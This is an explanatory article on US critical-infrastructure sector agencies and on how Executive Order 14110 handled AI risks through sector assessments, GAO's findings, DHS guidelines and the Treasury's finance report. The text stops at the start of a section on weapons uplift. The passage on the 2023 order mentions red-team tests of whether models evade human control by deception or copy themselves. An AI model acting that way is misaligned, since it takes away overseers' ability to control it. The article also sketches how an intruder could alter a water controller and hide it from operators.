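# AI threats to critical infrastructure and the government departments that apply safety standards

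## How the protection of infrastructure was divided among departments before 2023

Since the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, United States law has defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating effect on national security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Presidents have reused this definition ever since. Examples include power grids, waterworks, payment networks, hospitals and railways. Companies, cities and local utilities own most of these systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), pointed out in its 2023 report to Congress that the whole country bears the risk when they fail.

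Artificial intelligence (AI) can harm infrastructure in three ways. Attackers can use AI to find weaknesses in a system and break into it. They can also target the AI an operator has installed, for instance by feeding it false data. The AI can also fail without being attacked and give a wrong forecast or instruction that the operator acts on. Operators still have good reasons to install AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes both possible improvements in the operation of water and energy systems and the added exposure to cyberattack.

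When AI became a federal concern, the United States had been dividing responsibility for protecting infrastructure among its departments for more than 25 years, and the same departments became responsible for addressing AI threats to it.

### Office computers and control computers

Much of the danger depends on what a computer is connected to. Information technology (IT) stores and moves data, such as email, bills and customer records, while operational technology (OT) controls physical equipment, such as valves, turbines and circuit breakers.

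In a town's water tank, for example, a sensor measures the depth of the water and sends the figure to a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller. The controller continuously compares the depth with two limits set by an engineer. It might start the pump when the depth drops below three metres and stop it at five metres. A screen in the control room shows the depth to an operator. The sensor, controller and screen are OT, while the billing system in the utility's office is IT.

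Breaking into the billing system gives a thief names and bank details but doesn't stop the water supply. An intruder who reaches the controller, however, can set the upper limit of a six-metre tank to nine metres, and the pump will run until the tank overflows. If the intruder also falsifies the depth on the operator's screen, nobody in the control room has a reason to step in.

OT is also harder to update. An office worker can restart a laptop to install a security update, but a utility may have to stop a pump to restart its controller, so old software often stays in use for many years. Utilities once kept OT separate from their office computers, but many have since connected the two so that engineers can monitor the pumps remotely. This connection gives an intruder in the office network a possible route to the pumps.

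### From a commission in 1996 to a statute in 2021

On 15 July 1996, President Bill Clinton issued *Executive Order 13010*, which named eight critical infrastructures: telecommunications, electric power, gas and oil storage and transport, banking and finance, transportation, water supply, emergency services, and continuity of government. The order distinguished physical threats to property from "cyber threats", which it defined as electronic or computer-based attacks on the components that control infrastructure. Tampering with a water system's controller would fit that definition.

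Clinton set up a commission to propose a national policy and any changes in law or regulation it would need, but he did not yet assign any department a sector to look after. Ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury, the Department of Energy and the FBI, could each nominate up to two members. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was not one of the ten, although water supply was on the list of critical infrastructure. Nor were any of the independent commissions that regulated electricity, telephones and nuclear plants.

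Two years later, President Clinton's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998) divided infrastructure into sectors and assigned each a lead agency: the Treasury for banking, Energy for electric power, oil and gas, the EPA for water, Commerce for information and communications, and others for transport, health and emergency services. A senior official from each agency would work with a counterpart from the industry on a plan for the sector. They would assess the sector's weaknesses, recommend remedies and work out how to detect and contain an attack.

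This was designed as a partnership, and Clinton preferred that companies take part voluntarily. He wanted to avoid new regulation as far as feasible. Market incentives would come first, and agencies would regulate only after "a material failure of the market" to protect Americans' health, safety or well-being. A national coordinator in the White House would bring the agencies together but not "direct Departments and Agencies". Later presidents changed the names, the sectors and the coordinator, but kept most of this arrangement.

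After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created DHS. President George W. Bush's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-7* (2003) made its secretary the coordinator of infrastructure protection. Bush's main concern was terrorism. He called the lead agencies "sector-specific agencies" and gave several sectors to DHS, including information technology and telecommunications, which Clinton had assigned to Commerce. He also added agriculture as a sector and assigned it to the Department of Agriculture. The agencies' duties remained mild. They had to collaborate with companies and local governments, conduct or "facilitate" assessments of their weaknesses, and "encourage" them to manage their risks.

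The list of 16 sectors dates from February 2013, when President Barack Obama replaced Bush's directive with *Presidential Policy Directive -- Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, usually known as PPD-21. Obama widened the focus from terrorism to "all hazards", including storms, pandemics, industrial accidents and cyberattacks. He described energy and communications as uniquely critical because every other sector depends on them. The new list no longer had separate entries for postal services and national monuments, as Bush's had.

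The scheme rested on presidential directives, which any later president could rewrite, until Congress put part of it into law on 1 January 2021 in that year's defence act. The sector-specific agencies became sector risk management agencies (SRMAs). The U.S. Code's *Sector Risk Management Agencies* requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to review the list of sectors and their agencies at least every five years and recommend any changes. The president, who still decides what is on the list, then has 180 days to act on a recommendation.

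GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) found that the act also expanded the duties of SRMAs. Under section 665d of title 6 of the U.S. Code, an SRMA must assess the risks of its sector as a whole, pass on information about threats, support the response to incidents, help plan for emergencies, and run programmes that help operators identify and reduce their risks. The section gives it the task of "recommending" protective measures, but no power to make rules, inspect plants or fine owners. An SRMA has to rely on other laws for its powers, which differ enormously between departments.

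### The memorandum of April 2024

President Joe Biden replaced Obama's directive on 30 April 2024 with the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024), or NSM-22. The memorandum restated the model, keeping all 16 sectors and leaving each with the department Obama had chosen.

Clinton had treated regulation as a last resort, but Biden made minimum security requirements a primary responsibility of the federal government. He wrote that voluntary approaches had reduced risk over the previous decade, "but more must be done", and he directed departments with regulatory powers to use them. Each SRMA had to assess its sector every two years and write a plan that included, where necessary, minimum requirements for operators and a way to put them into effect. If an SRMA lacked the power to do so, it had to draft a request to Congress.

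That last instruction implied that some lead departments could not compel anyone. Biden gave the SRMAs and CISA 270 days to report on the worst gaps in the government's power to require and enforce security. The deadline fell on 25 January 2025, five days after he left office, and the next administration paused the memorandum's implementation. Within days of the memorandum's release, experts had told CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, that it left gaps only Congress could fill.

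The memorandum has no provision specifically for AI. The closest provision is an instruction to SRMAs to take account of national priorities such as climate change and "emerging technology" when they manage their sectors' risks.

### What CISA coordinates

Congress created CISA within DHS in 2018, and Biden's memorandum made its director the National Coordinator for infrastructure. The role exists because failures spread between sectors. A power cut stops water pumps, and a hospital without water cannot stay open for long. The Department of Energy has expertise in the grid and the EPA in water systems, but neither is responsible for tracking how a failure in one affects the other.

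Under the White House memorandum, SRMAs send CISA data about the assets in their sectors. CISA combines the data, looks for risks that cross between sectors, and sends its analysis back. It also reviews the requirements that SRMAs propose, so that a company working in two sectors does not face contradictory demands. CISA keeps a non-public list of "systemically important entities", organisations whose failure could do national damage.

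CISA also offers operators technical help and risk assessments. After a cyberattack, it leads the federal effort to help the victim, while the FBI leads the investigation of the attacker.

A coordinator of this kind cannot overrule the departments it coordinates. Biden defined "coordinate" as a process of reaching consensus. If CISA and an SRMA disagree, the dispute goes to a council that CISA's director co-chairs with an official from one of the SRMAs, and then to the National Security Council in the White House. Clinton's 1998 coordinator had similarly limited power.

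CISA has had little general power over private operators, but the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in March 2022, will give it some. The act will require companies and public bodies across all 16 sectors to report a cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. Infosecurity Magazine cites an estimate that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply, and CISA would be able to subpoena information. These requirements will not take effect until CISA publishes its final rule. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and then a target of May 2026, after which the government moved the target to September 2026. The act does not set any standard for preventing attacks.

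### The 16 sectors

DHS leads eight of the 16 sectors alone and shares two more, largely because Bush and Obama gave it the sectors that did not clearly belong to another department. The list of sectors and lead departments comes from the 2024 White House memorandum. The regulators that work alongside the lead departments get their powers from separate laws, most of them much older than the sector model, and few of those powers cover a whole sector.

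| Sector | Lead department (SRMA) | Main federal bodies that can bind some or all operators |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | DHS | EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, on accidents; DHS, on security at high-risk sites, until that power lapsed in July 2023 |
| Commercial facilities | DHS | No general security regulator |
| Communications | DHS | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) |
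| Critical manufacturing | DHS | No general security regulator |
| Dams | DHS | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), for non-federal hydropower dams |
| Defense industrial base | Department of Defense | Department of Defense, through its contracts |
| Emergency services | DHS | No general security regulator |
| Energy | Department of Energy | FERC, for the reliability of the high-voltage grid |
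| Financial services | Department of the Treasury | Federal Reserve, Comptroller of the Currency, Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, Securities and Exchange Commission, Commodity Futures Trading Commission |
| Food and agriculture | Departments of Agriculture and of Health and Human Services | Food and Drug Administration; Department of Agriculture |
| Government services and facilities | DHS and the General Services Administration | DHS, through cybersecurity directives to federal civilian agencies |
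| Healthcare and public health | Department of Health and Human Services | Food and Drug Administration, for medical devices; the department itself, for patient data |
| Information technology | DHS | No general security regulator |
| Nuclear reactors, materials and waste | DHS | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) |
| Transportation systems | DHS and the Department of Transportation | Transportation Security Administration and Coast Guard, on security; Federal Aviation Administration and others, on safety |
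| Water and wastewater systems | EPA | EPA, together with the states |

States have their own powers, especially over local electricity distribution, insurance and drinking water. Unusually, a non-profit body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and they become binding once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them.

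### Leading a sector and having power over it

A Sector Risk Management Agency (SRMA) leads the government's work to protect a sector. It knows the companies, studies the risks and gives advice, which operators are free to ignore. A sector regulator has the power to set rules that operators must follow by law, and to enforce them. Sometimes one agency does both jobs.

Suppose engineers discover a dangerous flaw in the controller at the water tank, and a nuclear plant and a car factory use the same model. The NRC can order the nuclear plant's owner to fix the flaw and can suspend the plant's licence if the owner refuses. DHS leads both the nuclear sector and critical manufacturing, which includes the car factory, but it can only warn the owners and offer help. The car factory has no regulator equivalent to the NRC, so its managers can leave the flaw unfixed.

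In the water sector, the EPA is both the sector risk management agency (SRMA) and the regulator, but leading the sector does not expand its legal powers. It can require a utility to fix an insecure controller only if the Safe Drinking Water Act or another statute lets it order that kind of repair, and lawyers can dispute whether a law about clean water covers computer security.

One argument for keeping the jobs apart is that a company may be readier to admit a weakness to an official who cannot fine it. Clinton's 1998 plan for industry-run centres, where companies would pool information about attacks, relied on similar reasoning. The centres were to have no part in regulation or law enforcement, and he suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, as a partial model. The drawback is that a department can understand a danger well and still be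 unable to make anyone act on it.

When a president tells sector risk management agencies (SRMAs) to deal with AI, the likely results are assessments, guidance and meetings. Operators have to change how they use AI in control rooms only if a regulator with statutory authority issues a rule or Congress passes a new law.

### Why presidents asked the commissions instead of ordering them

Several of the strongest regulators, including the NRC, the FCC and FERC, are independent commissions. Congress gave their members fixed terms and often barred presidents from dismissing them except for causes such as neglect of duty or misconduct. The Supreme Court upheld such protection in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A president could fill vacancies on a commission and usually choose its chair, but had no easy way to punish a commissioner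 who disregarded White House policy.

So presidents tended to phrase their instructions to the commissions as requests. In a 2011 executive order, reproduced in JURIST's *Regulation and Independent Regulatory Agencies*, Obama wrote that each independent agency "should" publish a plan for reviewing its old regulations. In an order to an ordinary department, he would have written "shall".

The 2013 infrastructure directive and the 2024 memorandum both define "Federal departments and agencies" to exclude independent regulatory agencies. Biden's command that departments and agencies with regulatory authority "shall utilize regulation" to set minimum requirements therefore did not apply to the NRC, the FCC or FERC, which oversee some of the most dangerous and most widely shared equipment in the country.

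Biden gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) their own paragraphs. He wrote that the NRC "shall oversee" how its licensees protect reactors and nuclear materials, which was already its job by law. Obama had wanted the FCC to work with the industry on best practices. Biden went further and wrote of "requiring, as appropriate, regulated entities to take specific actions", though still only to the extent that the law permitted.

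The commissions have since lost much of this insulation. In February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered "so-called independent agencies" to submit their significant draft rules to the White House for review before publication (Federal Register, 2025). The following month he dismissed an FTC commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, without cause. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three and overruled the 1935 decision (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power and "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive" (quoted in Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026).

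*Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (DLA Piper, 2026) concludes that presidents may now remove the heads of most independent regulators at will. A separate ruling on the same day exempted the Federal Reserve. A president who wants the NRC or the FCC to regulate AI can press much harder than Biden could in 2024, since commissioners who refuse may lose their posts. The commission still makes the rule, and only within the authority Congress has given it.

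## The 2023 executive order and the first sector risk assessments

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Two parts of the order concern infrastructure directly. In section 4.3, Biden instructed the departments that lead the 16 critical infrastructure sectors to assess how AI might endanger those sectors, and he set out steps from those assessments to guidelines and then to binding rules. In section 4.2, he required the developers of the largest AI models to report to the government. Other parts covered subjects such as AI in hiring and housing, and how AI might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

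Biden relied on the existing sector model. Like Obama's 2013 directive, his order excludes the independent commissions from its definition of "agency", so Biden only "encouraged" bodies such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to contribute to the assessments.

### The path from assessments to rules

Section 4.3 began by requiring each sector risk management agency (SRMA), and each department with regulatory power over infrastructure, to send the Secretary of Homeland Security an assessment of the risks of using AI in its sector. The first assessments were due within 90 days, at the end of January 2024, and new ones at least once a year after that. Each assessment had to cover how AI could expose systems to critical failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks, and how to reduce that exposure. CISA would coordinate the work.

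The order also gave the Treasury 150 days, until 28 March 2024, to publish a report on how banks and other financial institutions could best manage AI-specific cybersecurity risks.

DHS had until 27 April 2024, 180 days after the order, to write safety and security guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators. The guidelines had to incorporate the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Department of Commerce.

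The next step could have placed new legal requirements on operators. Within 240 days of the guidelines' completion, the president's national security adviser and the director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews draft regulations, had to bring together the departments with authority over infrastructure. Those departments would "develop and take steps" to make the guidelines, or suitable parts of them, mandatory. Biden again only encouraged the independent commissions to consider doing the same.

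The order also told the Secretary of Homeland Security to establish an AI Safety and Security Board, with experts from companies, universities and government, to advise on AI in infrastructure. It set no deadline for doing so.

Suppose a town's water utility installs an AI system that predicts demand and decides when to fill the tank. Under Biden's plan, the EPA's assessment might have described how a wrong prediction could leave the tank empty. DHS might then have advised utilities to set fixed limits in the pump's controller that the AI could not override. Finally, the EPA would have looked for a law that allowed it to make this advice a requirement. A weak assessment would have left DHS with less to base its advice on and the EPA with less evidence to justify a rule.

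Section 4.3 also required the Department of Defense and DHS to test AI tools, such as large language models, for finding and fixing weaknesses in government software. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which tracked each task in the order, recorded that CISA had completed its pilot project by the end of April 2024.

### The reporting duty for AI developers

Section 4.2 of the order rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president place demands on private industry for national defence. Biden used it to give the Department of Commerce 90 days to start collecting reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters and strong performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its examples were helping non-experts obtain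 weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to block such uses.

Nobody can test a model for these abilities before it exists, so Biden also set a threshold that companies could calculate in advance, based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences.

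The order required owners of computing clusters to report the clusters' location and total computing power if the machines were in a single data centre, had fast connections between them, and had a combined theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at this threshold could perform the 10^26 operations needed to train a reportable model in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, at full capacity. At 40 per cent of capacity, it would take about 29 days.

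Developers had to tell the government about:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated intruders;
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and how they kept them secure;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and the steps taken in response.

Until NIST published guidance on red-teaming, the results that companies reported to Commerce had to include any tests of whether a model could discover and exploit software vulnerabilities, use software tools to influence real events, copy itself, or help people obtain biological weapons. The tests on software vulnerabilities matter most to a utility, because an intruder could use the same ability to break into a control system. However, section 4.2 of the order has no procedure for Commerce to pass the results to the departments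 that lead the sectors.

A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply but measures danger only indirectly. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would fall just below it, whatever the model could do. The threshold also had little to do with the AI that operators were installing. A program that predicts a town's demand for water needs a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations, but its failure could still cut off the supply. Section 4.2 covered what attackers might do with the most powerful models, while section 4.3 covered the safety of AI in control rooms.

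Commerce began collecting information in January 2024. Stanford HAI rated the task as "in progress" that spring, partly because the department had not revealed which companies had to comply. By October, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), companies had told Commerce about their red-team results, plans to train powerful models and large computing clusters. Commerce had proposed a rule in September that would require such reports every quarter. Section 4.3 of the order placed no comparable duty on companies that run power stations, waterworks or hospitals.

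### What GAO found in the first assessments

Nine agencies sent their assessments to DHS on schedule. On 29 January 2024 the White House reported in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that agencies had completed every task due within 90 days. The Department of Energy published a summary of its findings in April, but Stanford HAI found no conclusive public evidence that the other agencies had completed their assessments.

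The Government Accountability Office (GAO) was able to read all the assessments. Its report *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, published on 18 December 2024, covers 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors and a separate one for election infrastructure, which belongs to the government services and facilities sector.

The auditors rated each assessment on six activities, which they took from existing federal guidance on risk and checked with experts, including some at DHS. An assessment "fully addressed" an activity if it contained all the required elements, and "partially addressed" it if it contained at least one.

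| Activity | Fully addressed | Partially addressed | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identify the uses of AI in the sector | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identify the potential risks | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluate the level of each risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Match those measures to the risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

All 17 assessments listed uses of AI, and 16 listed protective measures, such as testing AI systems before use, keeping backup systems, and installing a "kill switch" to shut down a compromised system. The agencies did much worse at deciding which risks were serious and which measures would reduce each risk.

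To identify a risk fully, an agency had to describe the threat, the vulnerability it could exploit, the likelihood that it would succeed, and the impact, or how much harm would follow. Most assessments covered all of these except likelihood. Only one included likelihood, and it did not receive full marks. None of the 17 assessments evaluated the level of risk, which requires combining likelihood with impact.

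Some assessments were also weak on the final activity. One listed measures against attackers who use AI but did not link them to particular risks. In another, the agency wrote that several strategies could keep a network reliable but did not name them. GAO attributed this weakness partly to the missing risk levels, since an agency that has not ranked its risks has trouble deciding where to apply protective measures.

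Scores varied little between sectors. Fourteen assessments fully addressed three of the six activities, while those for finance, water and government facilities fully addressed two. GAO did not link sectors to its detailed findings, because the assessments could contain sensitive information, but its totals show that the assessment for government facilities was the weakest, with four activities entirely unaddressed. The table records such failures for only four activities, so this must be the assessment that identified neither potential risks nor ways to reduce them.

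GAO based its marks on whether the required elements were present, not on whether the agencies' conclusions were correct, so an agency could have earned full marks with a poor estimate of likelihood.

### Why likelihood and impact are both needed

An invented example shows what the assessments lacked. A power company uses two AI systems. One prepares customers' bills and has a 0.2 chance each year of making an error that costs $1 million. The other predicts demand for the control room and has a 0.001 chance each year of causing a blackout that costs $1 billion. Multiplying the chance by the loss gives the average loss per year:

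- Billing: 0.2 × $1 million = $200,000
- Demand prediction: 0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million

The billing error is 200 times as likely as the blackout, but the blackout is five times as great a risk. A manager who looked only at likelihood would spend money on the wrong system.

A manager who looked only at impact would pick the right system in this case, but not in every case. If the yearly chance of the blackout were 0.0001, its average yearly loss would be $100,000, half that of the billing error. The two risks are equal when the yearly chance of a blackout is 0.0002.

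Suppose the company can buy a safeguard for $300,000 a year that halves one of the two original risks. It would prevent an average loss of $500,000 if applied to demand prediction, but only $100,000 if applied to billing, which is less than it costs. The company cannot tell whether the safeguard is worth buying without estimating how likely each loss is.

A rough estimate is often enough. If engineers could say only that the chance of a blackout was between 0.0005 and 0.005, the average loss would be between $500,000 and $5 million. Even the lower figure is above the $200,000 for billing.

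A government may reasonably give rare disasters more weight than their average loss alone would justify. A company can survive a series of $1 million errors, but a single loss of $1 billion might bankrupt it, and a long blackout could kill people. The government still needs to know roughly how rare these disasters are, or it could spend its whole budget on ones that will almost certainly never happen.

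### How the agencies explained the gaps

Most of the agencies told GAO that AI was changing too quickly and that they had too little data on how their sectors used it. CISA officials said there were few past cases to learn from. An engineer can use decades of records to estimate how often a common type of pump fails, but no such records existed for AI that schedules pumps.

The agencies also blamed the 90-day deadline, and most said they had followed the guidance and template that DHS gave them at the end of 2023. DHS had not asked them to estimate likelihood, evaluate the level of risk or match protective measures to risks. These omissions correspond closely to the three activities that no agency completed. CISA coordinated the exercise, issued the template and was responsible for nine of the 17 assessments, so the gaps came partly from CISA.

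CISA issued a new template in August 2024, ten months after the order. It asked agencies to match protective measures to particular uses of AI and to express risks as percentages or rankings, but according to GAO it still did not fully cover likelihood. Because the omission lasted this long, the shortage of data, and perhaps a reluctance to publish guesses as numbers, explain it better than lack of time does.

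Seventeen of the 18 industry councils that answered GAO's questions said their lead agency had asked for their views on AI risks. A lack of contact between officials and operators therefore does not fully explain the missing estimates.

GAO recommended that DHS quickly fix the guidance and send it to all the agencies. DHS agreed and promised the additions by 31 March 2025. The second round of assessments was due at the end of January, so a third round would have been the first to benefit. By February 2026, DHS had moved its target to 31 March 2027, according to GAO.

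### The AI Risk Management Framework

After the sector-wide assessments, the next task was to advise individual operators. The order made NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, the starting point for this advice. Any organisation that designs, buys or uses AI can follow the framework voluntarily. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage.

A water utility that wanted AI to control its pump could apply them as follows:

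- **Govern.** The managers decide who is responsible for the system, who can switch it off, and how much risk they will accept.
- **Map.** Engineers write down what the system does, what data it needs, and what happens if it is wrong. They might find that a hospital at the end of the pipe would be the first to lose pressure.
- **Measure.** They run the system on demand data from past years and count how often it would have let the tank fall too low. They continue to count after installation.
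- **Manage.** They act on the results, for example by keeping fixed limits in the controller, training staff to take over, or removing the system.

These steps would make it harder for a utility to install AI without thinking about failure. They do not set how safe the system has to be, because each organisation chooses its own tolerance for risk. One utility might accept a tank running dangerously low once in ten years, and another utility once in a hundred, and both could say they followed the framework.

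Measuring is often the hardest of the four functions. Financial institutions told the Treasury in late 2023 that they had put all four into practice, but many found it difficult to set workable rules for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They also had few good ways to test large language models for security weaknesses. A small utility could expect to find this harder than banks do, because banks have long experience of checking mathematical models.

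### The DHS guidelines of April 2024

DHS completed its guidelines on 26 April 2024, one day before the deadline. Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* describes how CISA combined the sector assessments, sorted the dangers into three categories, and organised its advice around the four NIST functions.

The categories are attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. They call for different remedies. Suppose the AI at the water utility leaves the tank empty. If an attacker used AI to steal an engineer's password and change the settings, stronger login checks would help. If someone corrupted the sensor data that the AI relied on, the utility would need to verify its data. If the AI had not been trained on demand as high as this year's heatwave caused, neither measure would have helped,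 but a fixed minimum water level in the controller would. That minimum might also help against corrupted data, provided the controller had a separate, trustworthy sensor.

The guidelines also describe how infrastructure operators were using AI at the beginning of 2024. The agencies had identified more than 150 beneficial uses, which CISA grouped into ten categories, including event detection, forecasting, physical security and customer service. Operators mostly used AI for work they had already partly automated. Predictive AI was the most common type, and the agencies reported less use of AI for more complex or uncertain tasks such as optimisation and simulation, though they expected these uses to grow. Most of AI's potential to cause serious physical harm by itself therefore still lay in the future, so it was a comparatively easy time to set requirements.

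The agencies recommended familiar protective measures, such as checking suppliers, planning for incidents and training staff. They added measures specific to AI: testing data and models, having people monitor automated processes, and setting policies on when staff may use AI. DHS advised each operator to adapt the measures to its own circumstances. For example, a company that builds its own AI can change the design, while one that buys a finished product may be able to control only its installation and monitoring.

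DHS had little basis for going further because the assessments it drew on contained no levels of risk. It could describe kinds of danger but not rank them by sector or use. An operator who could afford only one improvement could not have used the categories to decide which one to make.

### The Treasury's report on finance

The US Treasury published *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* on 27 March 2024, a day early. The report is based on 42 interviews with banks, technology companies, anti-fraud firms and others. The participants did not agree on what "artificial intelligence" meant. The report records what these organisations believed and said about themselves, and the Treasury cautioned that it was not an authoritative measurement of AI use.

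Financial firms had used AI to detect fraud for more than a decade but were cautious about generative AI. They expected attackers to use it to write more persuasive fraudulent messages, imitate people's voices and faces, create new variants of malware, and find weaknesses faster than defenders could fix them. The Treasury concluded that attackers would probably have the advantage at first. Most successful attacks so far had involved deception and false identities. Many experts thought firms could handle most AI-related risks the same way as other computer risks.

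The Treasury found that small institutions were falling behind large ones. One large firm had about 400 employees working on AI to prevent fraud. Another had trained models on its own records and estimated that the models cut fraud by half. A small bank has neither the staff nor enough past cases to train such a model, and financial firms rarely shared data on fraud with each other. The Treasury warned that criminals blocked by a large bank would probably move on to smaller ones. A firm assessing only its own risks would miss the danger that its protection could create for others.

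Much of the advice concerned suppliers and data. The Treasury suggested that banks ask vendors to disclose where their products use AI, which other companies' models they contain, and when those models change. It also suggested that banks track where their training data comes from, because an attacker who corrupts the data can change how a model behaves. It advised banks to secure AI at least as well as their other systems, and to prepare for AI that can defeat voice or video checks of a customer's identity.

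The report created no new duties, but regulators already supervised banks closely. Financial regulators told the Treasury that firms had to identify, monitor and control risks from AI as they would with any other technology. A bank examiner could therefore question a badly managed AI system without waiting for a rule that mentioned AI. Few other sectors had supervision of this kind.

Opinions on new regulation were divided. Every participant said that the existing rules left room for careful innovation, and some feared that state and federal regulators would impose conflicting requirements. The participants were mostly companies that would have to obey the rules or that sold products to those who would, and the interviews could not show whether existing rules protected customers well enough. The US Treasury called regulation an open question. It promised to map the rules that already applied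 and to help NIST develop a version of the AI Risk Management Framework for finance. In a follow-up report based on public comments it requested in 2024, the Treasury found that AI use was still increasing and highlighted risks involving privacy, bias and outside suppliers.

### The board and its framework of November 2024

DHS announced the AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024. According to Stanford HAI, its 22 members included technology executives, infrastructure operators, public officials, civil rights representatives and academics. The board had met three times by the end of October.

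Their main product was the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, which DHS released on 14 November 2024. The April guidelines had addressed owners and operators. The framework also covered their suppliers, on the reasoning that an operator cannot correct every fault in a product it didn't make.

Intelligence Community News' *DHS releases secure AI for critical infrastructure framework* reproduces the department's announcement, which lists recommendations for five groups:

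- Cloud and computing providers should check their suppliers, control access to their data centres, watch for unusual activity and offer a clear way to report it.
- AI developers should test their models for dangerous abilities, bias and weaknesses, and support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks to infrastructure.
- Infrastructure owners and operators should protect their systems and customer data, be open about their use of AI, and monitor how it performs.
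- Universities, consumer advocates and other civil society groups should help develop standards and research ways to test AI for use in infrastructure.
- Governments should support research, cooperate with other countries, and improve safety through laws and regulation.

InformationWeek's *DHS Releases Secure AI Framework for Critical Infrastructure* (2024) notes that DHS also grouped the tasks into five areas, including securing the computing environment and designing models responsibly.

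The framework encouraged operators to share information about performance with developers and researchers. If the pump-scheduling AI failed in one town during a heatwave, the utility could tell the developer, who could correct the fault before it affected other towns using the same product. Such reports would also have supplied some of the data on likelihood that the sector assessments lacked. But participation was voluntary, so a utility that feared embarrassment or a lawsuit could keep the failure to itself.

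CISA officials told GAO that the framework addressed the impact of AI failures but not their likelihood. So, a year after the order, operators still had no common method for deciding which AI risks to deal with first, although DHS had defined responsibilities in more detail.

### The missing step towards mandatory rules

The deadline to begin making the guidelines mandatory was 22 December 2024, 240 days after DHS completed them. A plan naming the regulators, the legal powers and the parts of the guidelines they would use could have been enough, because Biden had not required finished rules by then.

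There appears to be no public record that the White House took this step, though officials may have done preparatory work without publishing it. Stanford HAI's tracker shows no progress on the task, but the researchers stopped updating its status entries in June 2024. The White House's October list of completed actions includes the guidelines but no plan to make them binding, though the deadline was still almost two months away. Four days before the deadline, GAO still described the guidelines as something operators "can follow".

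The Secretary of Homeland Security, Alejandro Mayorkas, had argued for a voluntary approach. When he presented the roles framework in November, he said he expected the board's members to adopt it and persuade others to do so. GovTech's *DHS Issues Guidance on Adopting AI in Critical Infrastructure* reports his hope that wide adoption might delay or prevent premature regulation, which he feared would "suffocate our inventiveness". The order had treated voluntary guidelines as a step toward requirements, but Mayorkas presented the voluntary framework as a possible reason not to regulate yet. His department's announcement acknowledged that no comprehensive regulation of AI in infrastructure existed.

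Turning the guidelines into rules would have been difficult in any case. An inspector cannot easily judge whether a utility has established "an organizational culture of AI risk management", as the guidelines recommend. A regulator would have had to choose a more definite requirement, such as a test before installation, a manual override, or a duty to report failures. The order allowed for this by referring to "appropriate portions" of the guidelines. The choice would have been harder to justify without estimates of likelihood, because a regulator usually has to show that a rule's benefits are worth its costs.

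Even if this step had started on time, it would have led to binding rules only in sectors whose regulators already had suitable legal powers. The others would have continued to receive advice. The order's timetable also left only 29 days between this step and the end of Biden's term, while a federal rule normally takes many months of drafting and public comment. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and less than two weeks before the second round of sector assessments was due.

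## Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 2023 to 2026

In sections 4.1(b) and 4.4 of his 2023 Executive Order 14110, President Biden told several departments to find out whether AI could help someone obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, and to make that harder. An attacker with such a weapon could overwhelm a city's hospitals or close its railways without breaking into any computers.

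Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much AI improves a person's ability to do a harmful task, compared with the tools that person already had. A chatbot that only repeats an encyclopedia gives no uplift to someone who owns it. To measure uplift, researchers have to compare people who use AI with similar people who don't.

### What each weapon requires

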